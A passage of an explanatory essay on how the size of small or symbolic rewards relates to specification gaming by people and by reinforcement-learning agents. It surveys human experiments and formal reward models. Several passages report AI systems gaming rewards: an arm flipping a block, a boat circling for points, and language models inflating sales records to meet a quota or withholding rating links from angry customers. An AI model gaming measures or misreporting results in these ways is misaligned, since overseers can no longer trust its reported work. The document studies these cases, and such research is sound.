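# Small and symbolic rewards as drivers of specification gaming in people and learned agents

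## Reward size, gaming and the question that links them

People and trained machines sometimes put great effort into earning rewards worth almost nothing. Munis (2026) reported in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* that some Meta employees kept AI agents running for hours to raise their token counts while an internal leaderboard awarded titles such as "Token Legend". OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program that steered a racing boat in circles for points instead of finishing the race.

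Does the size of a reward predict how hard a person or a program will exploit it? Common sense suggests that it does, since a bigger prize should tempt more people to cheat. Studies that seem to disagree with each other may have measured different things, because "size" and "how hard" can each mean several things.

Specification gaming means scoring well on a stated measure in a way that defeats the measure's purpose. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post from the AI laboratory DeepMind, gives the example of a student who copies a classmate's homework and earns the mark without learning the material. It also describes a robot arm whose task was to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm earned the reward by flipping the block over.

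Reward hacking is specification gaming by a learned agent when the measure it games is its reward or a test score. Some researchers use the term only for exploits an agent learns during training. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) uses "deployment-time specification gaming" for cases where a finished model exploits a flaw in a task it is given. The distinction matters here because a training reward can change a model only during training, and afterwards the model has only what people tell it to go on.

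The homework mark and the height of the block are both proxies, measurable substitutes for something harder to measure. Skalse, Howe and colleagues gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), describing it as optimizing an imperfect proxy in a way that leads to poor performance on the true reward. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected total can never lower the expected total of the true reward. By that standard, most practical reward functions are hackable to some degree, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The standard depends on whether the true reward can fall when the proxy rises, not on the size of either reward, so a proxy that gives a thousandth of a point per success can be as hackable as one that gives a thousand points.

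Goodhart's law is the general form of the problem: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant split the law into four variants, which *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) lists as regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. In the regressional variant, choosing the top scorers also selects for luck. In the extremal variant, a relation that holds among ordinary scores breaks down among extreme ones. In the causal variant, the measure is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it, so raising the measure does not advance the goal. The adversarial variant is the only one in which someone deliberately looks for a gap between the measure and the goal.

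The same paper cites this literature's finding that the gap between proxy and goal widens with optimization pressure. Pressure here means how long and how well the agent searches, not the size of the reward. For example, a student with a free weekend can apply more pressure than one with ten minutes, whatever the prize.

### How a reward changes what a machine does

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent observes a situation, acts, and receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, often a set of probabilities, such as a 70% chance of turning left in a given position. Training adjusts the policy to make actions that lead to high rewards more likely.

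What counts is the return, the sum of all rewards from now on. A discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks the later ones:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Suppose γ is 0.99. A reward of 50 that arrives twenty steps from now adds 50 × 0.99²⁰, or about 41, to the return. One point at every step, forever, adds 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100. An agent that can have only one of the two does better with the single points. So a reward that looked negligible to the designer may contribute the most to the return.

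Many training methods subtract a baseline from the return, often the average return from the same situation, and call the difference the advantage. If a situation usually yields 10 and one action leads to 10.5, the action has an advantage of +0.5 and training makes it more likely. If the action leads to 9.5, training makes it less likely. A reward that every action earns equally therefore cancels out, however large it is, while a small bonus that only one action earns remains after the subtraction. The agent doesn't need to know that a reward exists, because the training algorithm uses the reward to update the action probabilities.

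### Reward scale, relative weight and stated stakes

A teacher might give pupils one point for each book they report having read and ten for each essay. A pupil can game this scheme by reporting books they haven't read.

If the teacher multiplies all rewards and penalties by 100, so that a book earns 100 points and an essay 1,000, the reward scale changes, meaning the numerical magnitude of the rewards. The class ranking stays the same, and a false report still earns a tenth as much as an essay. If the teacher instead raises books from one point to five and leaves essays at ten, the relative weight of books changes, meaning their size compared with the other rewards and costs the pupil faces. Two false reports then earn as much as an honest essay, instead of ten. The teacher can also leave the points unchanged and announce that the top scorer will go on a trip. This raises the stated stakes,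 meaning what an actor is told it will gain or lose, even if there is no trip.

When designers of artificial agents get relative weights wrong, it is most often because they misjudge a trade-off. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses a taxonomy of faulty proxies from Pan and colleagues that calls this error "misweighting" and lists it alongside ontological and scope errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives an example that fits, in which a drone earns reward for covering users with a signal, hovers near them and drains its battery to a dangerous level. Rewarding coverage was reasonable, but the battery was given too little weight relative to it.

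Experiments on people nearly always change relative weight too, even when the researchers describe the change only as a higher payoff. Someone who gets five dollars for a lie instead of one still feels the same discomfort about lying and runs the same risk of being caught. To change the reward scale alone, the experimenter would have to multiply the discomfort and the risk as well, which nobody can do. The closest alternative is to pay in points and change how many points equal a dollar. Results on human cheating are therefore weak evidence about reward scale in the strict sense, and mathematical results about reward scale are of little use for predicting how people respond to a doubled bribe.

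Stated stakes differ from both when the actor is a language model that has already been trained. In one of the tests that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built, the prompt contains a multiple-choice question and a statement that the grader will give the most points for a particular wrong answer. The test itself involves no training and the model never receives the points, so any effect they have must come from the model reading that statement.

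### Exploit rate and exploit effort

The exploit rate is the share of opportunities to game a measure that an actor takes. In another test from Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, a model has to record sales on the last day of the quarter. The valid sales fall short of its quota, but its emails contain several invalid ones, such as a colleague's sale. The researchers ran the same prompt 100 times and counted a run as gaming if the recorded total reached the quota. Sometimes the rate needs a correction for innocent behaviour. In their customer-service test, the model should send every customer a link for rating the conversation. The researchers subtract the share of friendly customers who get no link from the share of angry customers who get none, so a model that occasionally omits the link regardless of the customer's mood scores about zero.

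Exploit effort is the money, time or useful work that an actor gives up to game a measure. It can vary a great deal even when the exploit rate barely changes. If everybody in an office already pads a report, a larger bonus cannot raise the exploit rate, but it may well increase the time they spend padding. The exploit rate can also vary when gaming takes no effort. In coin-flip experiments, people toss a coin in private and earn money for reporting heads. If 75% report heads, when about 50% would if everyone were honest, then roughly half of those who tossed tails lied. Lying took no time or money, so these experiments can detect an effect on the exploit rate but not on effort.

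Averages can also mislead. Suppose ten people out of a hundred game a ranking and spend ten hours each on it. The organizer improves the prize, and thirty more join in for two hours each. The exploit rate rises from 10% to 40%, while the average effort per gamer falls from ten hours to four. A researcher who recorded only hours per gamer would conclude that better prizes make people try less hard.

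Evidence on lying shows a similar split. *The Truth About Lies* (Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, 2019) pooled 565 experiments and found that similar shares of people lied about a private die roll and about how many number puzzles they had solved, but the liars in the die-roll task exaggerated considerably more. Conclusions about the same people can therefore depend on whether a study counts liars or measures how much they exaggerate. The extent of a lie is not quite a measure of effort, though, since reporting a six takes no more work than reporting a four.

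### What would follow if size matters, and if it does not

The case for size comes from economics. The economist Gary Becker set it out in an essay of 1968 on crime, which a later volume reprinted: Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that a person offends if the expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. With Y for the income from the offence, p for the probability of conviction, f for the punishment and U for the person's utility function, the expected utility is

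EU = p·U(Y − f) + (1 − p)·U(Y)

For somebody indifferent to risk, this comes to Y − pf. With a prize of 10, a one-in-ten chance of getting caught and a penalty of 40, gaming is worth 6, so a person who could earn 8 from an hour of honest work will not game. With a prize of 15, gaming is worth 11, and the same person will game. People differ in their honest alternatives, their chances of getting caught and their willingness to break a rule, so each rise in the prize should lead a few more of them to game.

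The economic view can explain effort for small prizes because Becker defines income as "monetary plus psychic", so a title that impresses colleagues can be worth a lot. This definition could also make the theory untestable, because an economist could explain any amount of effort by assuming enough psychic income. According to FindLaw's summary of the model, Becker guards against this by assuming stable preferences, so the analyst may not invent a change of taste whenever a prediction fails. Two findings would count against the economic view. One is an exploit rate that stays flat as the payoff rises while the risks, penalties and alternatives stay the same. The other is heavy exploit effort for a prize that the same people, asked separately, value very little.

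On a threshold view, gaming depends only on whether it brings a net gain, however small. A maximizer choosing between returns of 10.00 and 10.01 always takes the 10.01, just as it would take 20. The exploit rate should therefore jump as soon as there is any net gain and stay level as the gain grows. Remarks in the technical literature often sound like this. Krakovna and colleagues warn that a very good algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution given only a slight misspecification, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* warns that agents can exploit "even small imperfections" in a reward. Neither warning quite amounts to the threshold view, because a small imperfection can yield a large reward. The Lego designers left out one detail, which way up the block should be, and the arm exploited that omission to collect the reward for height.

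A case from OpenAI shows how easily the two kinds of smallness are confused. After launching GPT-5.1, the company found that the word "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit largely to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them. OpenAI's short explanation is that "many small incentives" shape a model's behaviour, but two sentences later it writes that it had unknowingly given "particularly high rewards" for creature metaphors. The 76.2% figure doesn't measure how much higher the scores were, so the case cannot settle whether a tiny margin was enough.

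It would count against the threshold view if one agent's exploit rate rose steadily with the size of the prize, even though every prize was worth having. It would also count against the view if a capable agent found an exploit, stood to gain from it and did not use it. An agent that never found the exploit is not evidence either way.

The invariance view goes further and drops size altogether. Multiply every reward and penalty by the same positive number, and the return of every policy grows by that factor. The best policy is still the best, so a perfect maximizer behaves identically at any reward scale. Ng and colleagues proved something stranger in 1999, a result that *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) relies on. It concerns shaping rewards, small extra rewards for intermediate steps that make learning faster. A designer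 can add a shaping reward of the form

F = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

without changing the best policy. Here s is the situation before an action, s′ the situation after it, and φ any function that gives each situation a value, rather like a height on a hillside. The agent earns reward for going up and loses it for coming down. Without discounting, a round trip nets exactly zero, so the bonus can be enormous and still offer no profit from going in circles.

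A researcher could refute the invariance view by multiplying all rewards by the same factor, holding everything else in training fixed, and finding that the agent's gaming increases or decreases. Raising a single bonus does not test the view, because it changes that bonus's weight relative to the other rewards. The mathematics covers only the best policy, and real training usually stops short of it.

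The three views are less opposed than they look. Suppose a hundred maximizers would lose 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100 units by gaming, and each games whenever the prize exceeds its loss. Ten of them game at a prize of 10.5, and fifty do at 50.5. The group's exploit rate rises smoothly with the prize, as an economist would expect, although every member follows a threshold rule. Multiplying the prizes and the losses by a thousand leaves the same members gaming. A rising exploit rate in a group is therefore weak evidence that any member responds gradually. A flat rate is more informative, because in a group like this one it means that hardly any member's loss lies between the smallest and largest prizes on offer.

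## Paying to climb a ranking that pays nothing

At work, a high rank usually brings something else, such as a raise or a manager's good opinion. When an employee pads a score to move up a list, an observer can't tell whether the employee wanted the rank or the money that comes with it. *The Dark Side of Competition for Status* (Charness, Masclet and Villeval, 2013; published in *Management Science* in 2014) describes an experiment that removed the financial reward for rank. It paid everyone the same wage, then let people spend part of it on a better rank.

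The participants were 585 undergraduates in Rennes and Lyon. They worked in groups of three for ten periods, with new groups each period. They earned 10 experimental units, worth one euro, per period, whatever they did. The task was to turn numbers into letters for up to two minutes, using a key on the screen. The researchers chose it because it was dull, and they left two magazines in each cubicle for anyone who preferred to read.

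In the baseline version, participants saw only their own score. In the ranking version, three bars at the end of each period showed how everyone in the group had done. In another version, participants could buy up to 20 units of output that they had not produced, at five cents each, before the final bars appeared. Buying all 20 cost the whole wage for the period. In the sabotage version, participants could pay five cents to remove one unit from another member's score. The victim never learned who had done it, but everyone could see when a group member had bought output.

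The ranking, buying and sabotage versions each ran with and without symbols. With symbols, the top scorer's screen showed a "gold medal" and the bottom scorer's a "donkey hat". In both cases, participants' new partners in the next group could see their record of first and last places, but their rank never earned them money.

The plain ranking still raised participants' average output by about a quarter, from 23.15 units a period without feedback to 28.84. It also reduced the share of cases in which someone did no work from 7.77% to 0.60%.

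It also made some of them pay:

| Version | Participants who paid in a given period | Participants who paid at least once | Share of the period's wage that payers spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying output, no symbols | 15.34% | 35.00% | 27.95% |
| Buying output, with symbols | 15.20% | 41.33% | 25.55% |
| Sabotage, no symbols | 6.94% | 34.72% | 20.00% |
| Sabotage, with symbols | 13.75% | 51.39% | 25.55% |

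The figures for buying without symbols imply that the average buyer bought in a little over four of the ten periods and gave up about €1.20 of the €10 in wages.

Participants in second place bought more output than leaders did, and those in last place bought more still. Ties also increased buying, since a ranking keeps only the order of the scores and one extra unit is enough to get ahead. Some methods of training AI models on pairs of attempts also keep only the order. Saboteurs mostly targeted the person directly above them, but some sabotage had little to do with rank. People who had lost points to a saboteur in one period sabotaged more in the next, even though they were by then in a different group.

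Hard workers were more likely to pay. Among people of the same rank, those who had decoded more bought more output. Sabotage also rose with honest output, although it fell again among the most productive. So these participants had done the work and paid extra when it left them short of the rank they wanted, rather than using the shop to avoid work.

The symbols doubled the share of participants who sabotaged in a given period but did not change the share who bought output. They also seem to have lowered honest effort. In the ranking version the estimated loss was about 2.8 units a period, half of what the ranking had added, and in the other versions the loss was too small to distinguish from chance. Charness and colleagues had expected a drop, because earlier research suggests that a trivial reward can displace the pride people take in a task. They suggest that the medal and the hat motivated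 the most competitive participants and discouraged the rest. The drop is not a firm result, because an earlier draft by Charness, Masclet and Villeval (2011), *Competitive Preferences and Status as an Incentive*, with 345 participants, reported no difference in output between the ranking with symbols and the one without.

### How much the purchases prove

The score was meant to show who had decoded the most, and buying output defeats that purpose, so it counts as specification gaming. It is less clearly cheating, because the experimenters themselves sold the points, the instructions used neutral language, and the other group members could watch a bar grow. Nobody had to lie, as people do when they misreport a private die roll. The purchases are better evidence that people will pay for a rank than that they will break a rule for one. Sabotage is closer to ordinary wrongdoing because it hurt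 somebody and the saboteur stayed hidden, but the rules permitted it too.

The sums were also tiny: a buyer who spent 28% of a period's wage spent 28 cents. The chance of a better rank was therefore worth at least 28 cents to that buyer, which Becker's theory of crime can explain because it counts psychic income. The experiment cannot show how much more it was worth, because the price of a point never changed. Charness and colleagues answer that if people sabotage each other over such low stakes, they will probably do so more often when the economic stakes are higher. That may be true, but it assumes that gaming increases with the stakes, which they did not test.

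Most people did not pay in any given period, and without symbols about two thirds never paid. According to the paper, the low rate per period is realistic, since few employees sabotage a colleague every week, and some people may pay only when they risk finishing last or are close to first place. In most groups, one member is already in front and has little reason to pay, so the rate per period understates how many people would pay in the right position.

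Participants may have bought points to please the experimenter who offered them, an effect called experimenter demand. Charness and colleagues reply that they used none of their own students, kept contact with participants to a minimum and found no sign of this motive in a written questionnaire afterwards. They also argue that a wish to please could not explain all the differences between the versions of the experiment. In response to the suggestion that people were confused or bored, they say that the purchases followed a pattern, with payers reacting to ties and to the rank above them.

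The replies are fairly good. Curiosity about a new button could explain a first purchase, but without symbols more than three quarters of the purchases of output were repeats. The evidence is weaker for sabotage without symbols, since about half of it came from people doing it for the first time. The design lacks a version in which people could buy points but nobody would see a ranking afterwards. Any purchases in that version would have measured the effects of demand and boredom alone.

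### Getting ahead or looking good

The researchers prefer to explain this as a taste for status, meaning that people value a high position for its own sake. That explanation would be nearly circular if it didn't also predict who will pay and whom they will target. Someone who wants to be first should pay when behind or tied and should target the person just above, and participants did both. Someone acting only out of spite would have attacked the weakest member as readily as the strongest.

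In their 2011 draft, Charness and colleagues distinguish status seeking, which typically needs some public recognition, from competitive preferences, which make people enjoy beating others even if nobody finds out. Their experiment could not separate the two as reasons for valuing a rank, because participants' records were always on show.

The closest replication, Nieboer's *Positional enhancement in effort-based social comparisons* (2022), comes nearer to separating them. It used the same decoding software with 477 people in London. Groups again had three members and changed every period, and the wage was a flat £1. Buying the equivalent of one decoded letter cost five pence, or 5% of the wage, as in France. Nieboer removed the medals, the history of past ranks and every mention of ranking in the instructions, so that participants would not think the experimenter cared who came first.

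Depending on the version, between 39% and 71% of participants still paid for points at least once. This weakens the objection about experimenter demand, although participants saw a screen offering the points, and every version with such a screen ended in a comparison of scores. Novelty played some part, as about 32% of participants bought points in the first two periods and the share later settled between 15% and 20%.

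Nieboer varied what people knew when they bought. Participants who saw the other two scores first spent between 2.5% and 4.5% of their pay on average, while those who had to buy blind spent between 8.3% and 10.5%. Spending on the exploit more than doubled even though the prize, a taller bar on a screen, was the same in both cases. Participants who can see a rival's score can buy just enough to pass it, or save their money if the gap is too wide, but blind buyers who are keen to finish ahead need a margin of safety. About a quarter of the blind buyers paid in more than half of the periods, at roughly 35% of their wage each time.

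Charness and colleagues had tried something similar and found no clear effect. They blurred the other members' scores by up to two units in either direction, and the share of participants who sabotaged in a given period rose from 13.75% to 17.50%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The two results are compatible because an error of two units leaves most of the ranking visible when people produce more than twenty units each, whereas Nieboer's blind buyers knew nothing about their current rivals.

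Spending did not detectably differ between the blind version that later exposed purchases, by showing everyone's honest scores, and the one that never did. Replacing anonymous labels with first names did not reliably change spending either. Participants who wanted to pass for fast decoders should have spent less when exposure was certain. Nieboer concludes that the task set off "a rather pure desire to outrank others", which fits competitive preferences better than a wish for recognition.

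In London, as in France, lower-ranked participants bought more points. But at any given rank, the Londoners who had decoded more letters bought fewer points, the opposite of the French result. It is still unclear whether hard workers are the most eager to game a ranking.

Experiments that test knowledge rather than dull labour suggest the opposite about recognition. In *Image and Misreporting*, Ewers and Zimmermann (2012) gave participants a general-knowledge quiz, asked them for a yes-or-no assessment of how well they had done, and paid them if it was accurate. In one condition the answer stayed private, and in another each participant had to stand up and announce it to the room. The announced assessments were significantly higher. The common tendency to overrate oneself should have affected both conditions equally, so the difference was probably due to the audience.

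Their model shows how such a person weighs money against reputation. A participant who gives the answer x has the utility

U(x) = y·1(x) + αβ·E(p | x)

Here y is the payment for a correct report, and 1(x) equals 1 if the report is true and 0 if it is false. The performance that listeners expect after hearing x is E(p | x). The factor α is how much this person cares about their image, and β is how much the setting makes image matter, for instance through the size of the audience. A weak performer who knows the truth will claim to be strong if

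αβ·[E(p | yes) − E(p | no)] > y

Suppose strong performers average 8 correct answers and weak ones 4, there are equally many of each, and half of the weak ones claim to be strong. Those who claim to be strong then average 6.67 and the rest average 4, so a false claim raises a person's apparent score by 2.67. If telling the truth pays €2, lying is worthwhile for anyone who values one point of apparent performance at more than 75 cents. As more people lie, the average among those who claim to be strong falls, and so does the gain from lying. In this model, a larger payment for the truth keeps more people honest.

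In these two settings, people broke no rule by buying points or claiming to have done well. Clark, Keighley and Vasiljevic (2022) studied something closer to ordinary cheating in *Being Bad to Look Good*. They gave online participants ten trivia questions with no time limit and asked them not to look up the answers. Half expected their score to appear under a username on a public scoreboard whose top three places were gold, silver and bronze. The other half expected private feedback and were not told about a scoreboard. A further round allowed six seconds per question, too little time for a search, to check whether one group simply knew more.

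In the study with 444 participants, the scoreboard had no significant effect. In the study with 803, people who expected to appear on it scored higher in the untimed round and admitted to more searching, but the groups did equally well in the timed round. Across both studies, the correlation between the scoreboard and the untimed score was 0.10, so the scoreboard accounted for about 1% of the variation in scores. A more cautious pooling method that allows the true effect to differ between studies gave a similar estimate, but it was no longer significant. Money was also involved, since everyone had a one-in-five chance of a $1 bonus for a high score. The scoreboard may have made the competition for that dollar more vivid as well as putting reputations at risk. Clark and colleagues suspect that the effect would be larger among people who know each other, which is plausible because people with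 made-up usernames have little reputation to protect.

### Praise compared with a cash bonus

*Motivation, money, prestige and cheats* (Pascual-Ezama, Prelec and Dunfield, 2013) reports that a public mention led Spanish students to cheat and a sizeable sum of money did not, which suggests that the cash value of a reward is a poor guide to gaming. The students searched sheets of letters for pairs and earned about €3 in total for the sheets they handed in. Depending on the group, an experimenter checked the sheets, ignored them or shredded them. Cheating was common when nobody checked. In the group whose sheets the experimenter ignored but kept, students had finished only 47% of the sheets they declared.

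The researchers then offered new participants a reward for being the most efficient, measured by average time per sheet. Some could win an extra €10, and others could have their names announced to their class. Unsupervised students who could win the announcement spent significantly less time on the task than those offered no extra reward, but the €10 made no such difference. Pascual-Ezama and colleagues conclude that prestige increased cheating and money did not. They concede that €10 is a small sum, though it was about three times what students had earned from the task.

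The evidence for cheating is weaker than the conclusion suggests. Each group had only 20 people, and neither reward led students to declare more sheets. Both the money and the announcement also made students faster when an experimenter checked the work, and in that case the researchers interpret the speed as motivation. Since the contest rewarded speed, students without supervision may have hurried too. The number of sheets they really finished would be a more direct sign of cheating, and it did not differ.

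## Badges, streaks and small awards

Most badges go to anyone who does enough of the counted activity, whereas a place in a ranking depends on how other people score. A badge therefore offers less than the rank-only experiments did, since there is no rival to beat. People still change their behaviour to earn badges, and their effort tends to rise as they approach the threshold and fall once they have passed it.

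Anderson, Huttenlocher and colleagues (2013), in *Steering User Behavior with Badges*, explain this pattern with a model of a user on a site such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. The user has a preferred mix of activities, p, which includes everything they do away from the site. At each step the user chooses a mix x, a set of probabilities for what to do next. Departing from the preferred mix has a cost g(x, p), which the researchers set to the squared distance between the two. A badge gives the user a value V in every step after they earn it. The user also has a fixed chance of leaving the site for good after each step, and θ is the chance of staying. If a is the record of what the user has done so far, the utility is

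U(a) = V·1(a) + θ·Σ xᵢ·U(a + eᵢ) − g(x, p)

Here 1(a) is 1 if the record a qualifies for the badge and 0 otherwise, and a + eᵢ is the record after one more action of type i. One can solve this backwards from the threshold. Past it, the user has nothing left to gain and returns to the preferred mix. That gives the utility of having the badge, which determines the best behaviour one action short of it, then two actions short, and so on.

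Suppose a user can either vote on a question or do something else, prefers to vote 10% of the time, and has a 1% chance of leaving after each step. The badge is worth 0.5 per step, in the same units as the cost of departing from the preferred mix. The user's best probability of voting is 32% when they are 25 votes short of the badge, 43% when they are 10 short, and 50% when they are one short. A distant badge affects behavior less because the user may leave before earning it. Once the user has the badge, the probability immediately drops back to 10%.

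A more valuable badge has a larger effect in this model, but less than proportionally. Doubling the badge's value raises the probability of voting when one vote short of it from 50% to 71%. At a tenth of the value, the probability is 18%, and the badge still produces about a fifth of the extra voting. Anderson and colleagues found the same diminishing returns in their simulations, and also found that two equal badges placed some distance apart had more effect than one badge worth their combined value. Contrary to the simple threshold view, a single maximizer responds gradually here because it can shift its effort a little at a time instead of choosing between gaming and not gaming.

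Nobody has measured V for a real badge, however. Anderson and colleagues take V as given, so their data can support the predicted timing of effort but not the predicted effect of V's size. The data cover two voting badges on Stack Overflow from July 2008 to the end of 2010. Civic Duty requires 300 votes of any kind. Electorate requires 600 votes on questions, and at least one vote on a question for every four on answers. The researchers lined up each user's activity around the day the user won the badge. Votes of the rewarded kind rose substantially before that day, then fell almost at once to near their old level. In the days before winning Electorate, users also voted less on answers, which suggests that they shifted some effort to voting on questions.

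All of this is steering, meaning that a reward changes how much people do or what they do. Stack Overflow wanted more votes and got them. Steering becomes gaming when the counted action no longer serves its purpose, for instance when someone upvotes questions unread to reach the 600 question votes needed for the Electorate badge. One sign that this happened is that users' votes on questions were significantly more positive before they earned the badge than after. Careless upvoting would explain the difference, but so would the users who kept voting after earning the badge being harder to please.

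### How many users chase a badge

An average can rise steeply even if most people ignore the badge. Hoernle, Kehne and colleagues (2020), in *The Phantom Steering Effect in Q&A Websites*, also showed that part of the rise is a statistical illusion. A user is most likely to cross a threshold on a day when they happen to do a lot, so activity appears to peak on the day of the badge even if the user has never heard of it. For a user whose daily votes have mean μ and variance σ², and a badge that takes many votes to earn, the expected number of votes on the badge day is

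μ + σ²/μ

A user who casts ten votes on a random half of days and none on the others averages five a day. The user can only cross the badge threshold on a voting day, so a chart centred on the badge day shows ten votes that day, twice the average, even if the badge has no effect on voting. This illusion is concentrated around the badge day, so it cannot explain a rise that lasts for weeks or a collapse afterwards.

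Hoernle and colleagues studied 6,916 people who earned the Electorate badge between January 2017 and April 2019, and estimated how strongly each one responded to it. About 21% responded strongly. At the peak they cast roughly 15 more question votes a day than they otherwise would have, and after they earned the badge their voting fell almost to zero. Another 42% voted at the same rate throughout and apparently earned the badge by using the site as usual. The remaining 37% were in between.

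In a survey of 70 Stack Overflow users, 24% gave badges as a reason for taking part, while half said they wanted to increase their reputation score. That score is also a symbolic reward, so people who ignore badges may still care about their score.

Holders of the Electorate badge made up only 0.18% of everyone who voted on the site, but they cast 38.4% of all votes. If the strong responders voted about as much as other holders, fewer than one voter in 2,500 cast around 8% of the votes. If those people voted carelessly, readers would notice, even though nearly everyone else ignored the badge.

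### Keeping a streak alive

A streak counter sets a new threshold every day. On GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, one contribution extended a streak, and a second on the same day added nothing. Missing a day reset the count to zero. The counter therefore gave people with long streaks a strong reason to contribute once a day but no reason to contribute more.

Until 19 May 2016, GitHub profiles displayed the lengths of a developer's current and longest streaks. GitHub then removed both counters without warning. *How Gamification Affects Software Developers* (Moldon, Strohmaier and Wachs, 2020) compared the behaviour of 433,138 developers before and after the removal. Long streaks became rarer. Of the streaks that began in early 2016 and reached two weeks, 4.4% exceeded 100 days, compared with 2.0% of those that began a year later.

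The counter's effect was clearest on days when developers made only one contribution, the minimum needed to continue a streak. In streaks of at least 60 days, the share of these days fell from 36% before GitHub removed the counters to 32% after. Near the end of these streaks, it fell from over 40% to about 36%. So developers had probably made some contributions only to keep the count going. But most of the one-contribution days remained after the removal, perhaps because some working days produce only one contribution, or because GitHub kept a coloured calendar that still showed gaps.

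The evidence on weekend work is weaker. The share of contributions made at weekends fell from 21.88% in the year before the change to 21.79% in the year after. Among developers who had kept a streak of 20 days or more, it fell from 24.33% to 23.99%, about a third of a percentage point. Moldon and colleagues also fitted a model to the weeks right around the change and found much larger drops, between 2.4 and 9.9 percentage points depending on how many weeks they included. Because the estimate varies fourfold with that choice, it is a poor guide to the size of the effect. When they repeated the analysis with false dates, no earlier week in 2016 showed as large a drop, but some weeks in September and October showed similar ones. The counters probably got some people to work at weekends, but not many.

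How much of this was gaming is less clear. A one-line change made just before midnight counts toward a streak without amounting to a day's work, and Moldon and colleagues think such contributions were unlikely to be useful. They did not measure quality, though, and a one-line change can fix a serious bug. Their method may also have missed the most blatant gaming. Developers can invent a streak of any length by editing the recorded times of their contributions. The researchers excluded accounts with more than 100 impossible timestamps and assumed that subtler forgery was rare.

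### A T-shirt and a gift card

The hosting company DigitalOcean runs an event called Hacktoberfest, which in 2020 rewarded people with a T-shirt for sending pull requests to projects on GitHub. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, which a maintainer, often a volunteer, has to review. Some people sent worthless changes. domenic.me (2020), a maintainer's blog, shows one that added the heading "Great Work" to the introductory page of the HTML Standard, the document that defines the language of web pages. InfoQ (2020) quoted a complaint that maintainers had closed 11 spam requests in a day on one project with 485 watchers. If every watcher was notified of each request, they received more than 5,000 notifications in total.

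The Hacktoberfest senders typed two words into a web page, which takes a minute. The T-shirt only had to be worth more than that minute to them, so the case doesn't show that people will go to great lengths for one. Nearly all of the burden fell on the maintainers and watchers, which makes this a case of high damage with low exploit effort. It fits Becker's account of crime quite well, since the prize was small but the effort and the risk were smaller.

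DigitalOcean (2020) first changed which requests counted. From 3 October, a project's maintainers had to have opted in, and a maintainer had to merge the request, approve it or label it as accepted. The prize was still a T-shirt, but adding two words to a stranger's page was no longer enough to earn it. According to *Overcoming spam during Hacktoberfest*, in 2021 the organizers also began to ban people who sent several spam requests, added a tool for reporting abuse and gave the T-shirt less prominence. With so many changes in two years, nobody can tell whether playing down the prize made any difference by itself.

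Cases like this become famous because they went badly. People rarely write angry posts about badges that most people ignored, and the maintainers of well-known projects, who probably receive the most spam, also have the most readers. I Like Kill Nerds (2020), a blog that defended Hacktoberfest, blamed a few bad actors and argued that many of the newcomers would keep contributing. This may well be right, but neither the critics nor the defenders gave an exploit rate, which would require knowing how many people took part honestly. Even a low rate can cause a lot of damage. If 990 people send four useful pull requests each and ten people send 40 useless ones each, 1% of the participants produce 9% of the pull requests, and maintainers have to read all of them.

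*Motivational Spillovers from Awards* (Gubler, Larkin and Pierce, 2016) studies a better-documented attendance award at an industrial laundry in the American Midwest. Employees qualified if they had no unexcused absences in a month and never arrived five or more minutes late. Those who qualified put their names into a hat at a plant-wide meeting, and one won a $75 gift card. SHRM, an association for personnel managers, puts the chance of winning at about one in fifteen, which makes a qualifying month worth about $5, plus some recognition from managers and colleagues.

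The award made habitual latecomers more punctual, but they also learned exactly how late they could arrive and still qualify. Pierce told HR Reporter, in *Free rewards can be costly*, that there was a spike in the records of arrivals four minutes late, and that workers called in sick more often on the morning of a shift to avoid being late. Somebody who was going to be ten minutes late could stay in the draw by calling in sick instead of turning up, and the plant then lost a whole shift rather than ten minutes.

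Workers who had already been late once that month could no longer win the award, and they went back to their old habits. Like Stack Overflow users who have just earned a badge, they had nothing left to gain from the behaviour being counted. A monthly award like this therefore works best at the start of the month and becomes less effective as more workers are late.

Overall, the programme reduced the plant's daily productivity by 1.4%, but this figure doesn't measure the effect of the sick calls. The largest measured loss came from employees who, as far as the evidence shows, weren't gaming anything. Gubler and colleagues found that employees with above-average attendance before the award became 8% less efficient at their ordinary laundry tasks, which the award did not cover. The researchers think these employees resented seeing others rewarded for what they had always done without a reward.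 Gubler and colleagues conclude that even purely symbolic awards can lead to gaming and demotivation, but a draw for a $75 gift card is not purely symbolic, and their data cannot show whether a certificate would have led to the same sick calls.

### Awards that nobody can aim for

The badge, the streak, the T-shirt and the gift card all had published rules, so people knew what counted and how little of it was enough. An alternative is to reward people without telling them in advance what counts. *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards* (Gallus, 2017) tested this on the German-language Wikipedia, where many new volunteer editors soon quit.

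Each month from September 2012 to July 2013, Gallus identified everyone who had first edited a Wikipedia article the month before. After a script and then a manual check removed vandals, advertisers and people with only one contribution, about 370 candidates remained. Gallus randomly chose 150 of them to receive the "Edelweiss with Star", a small picture on their discussion page, and listed their names on an official page. The page gave no performance criteria and didn't mention the random draw. Because most Wikipedia editors use pseudonyms, the award could hardly help anyone's career.

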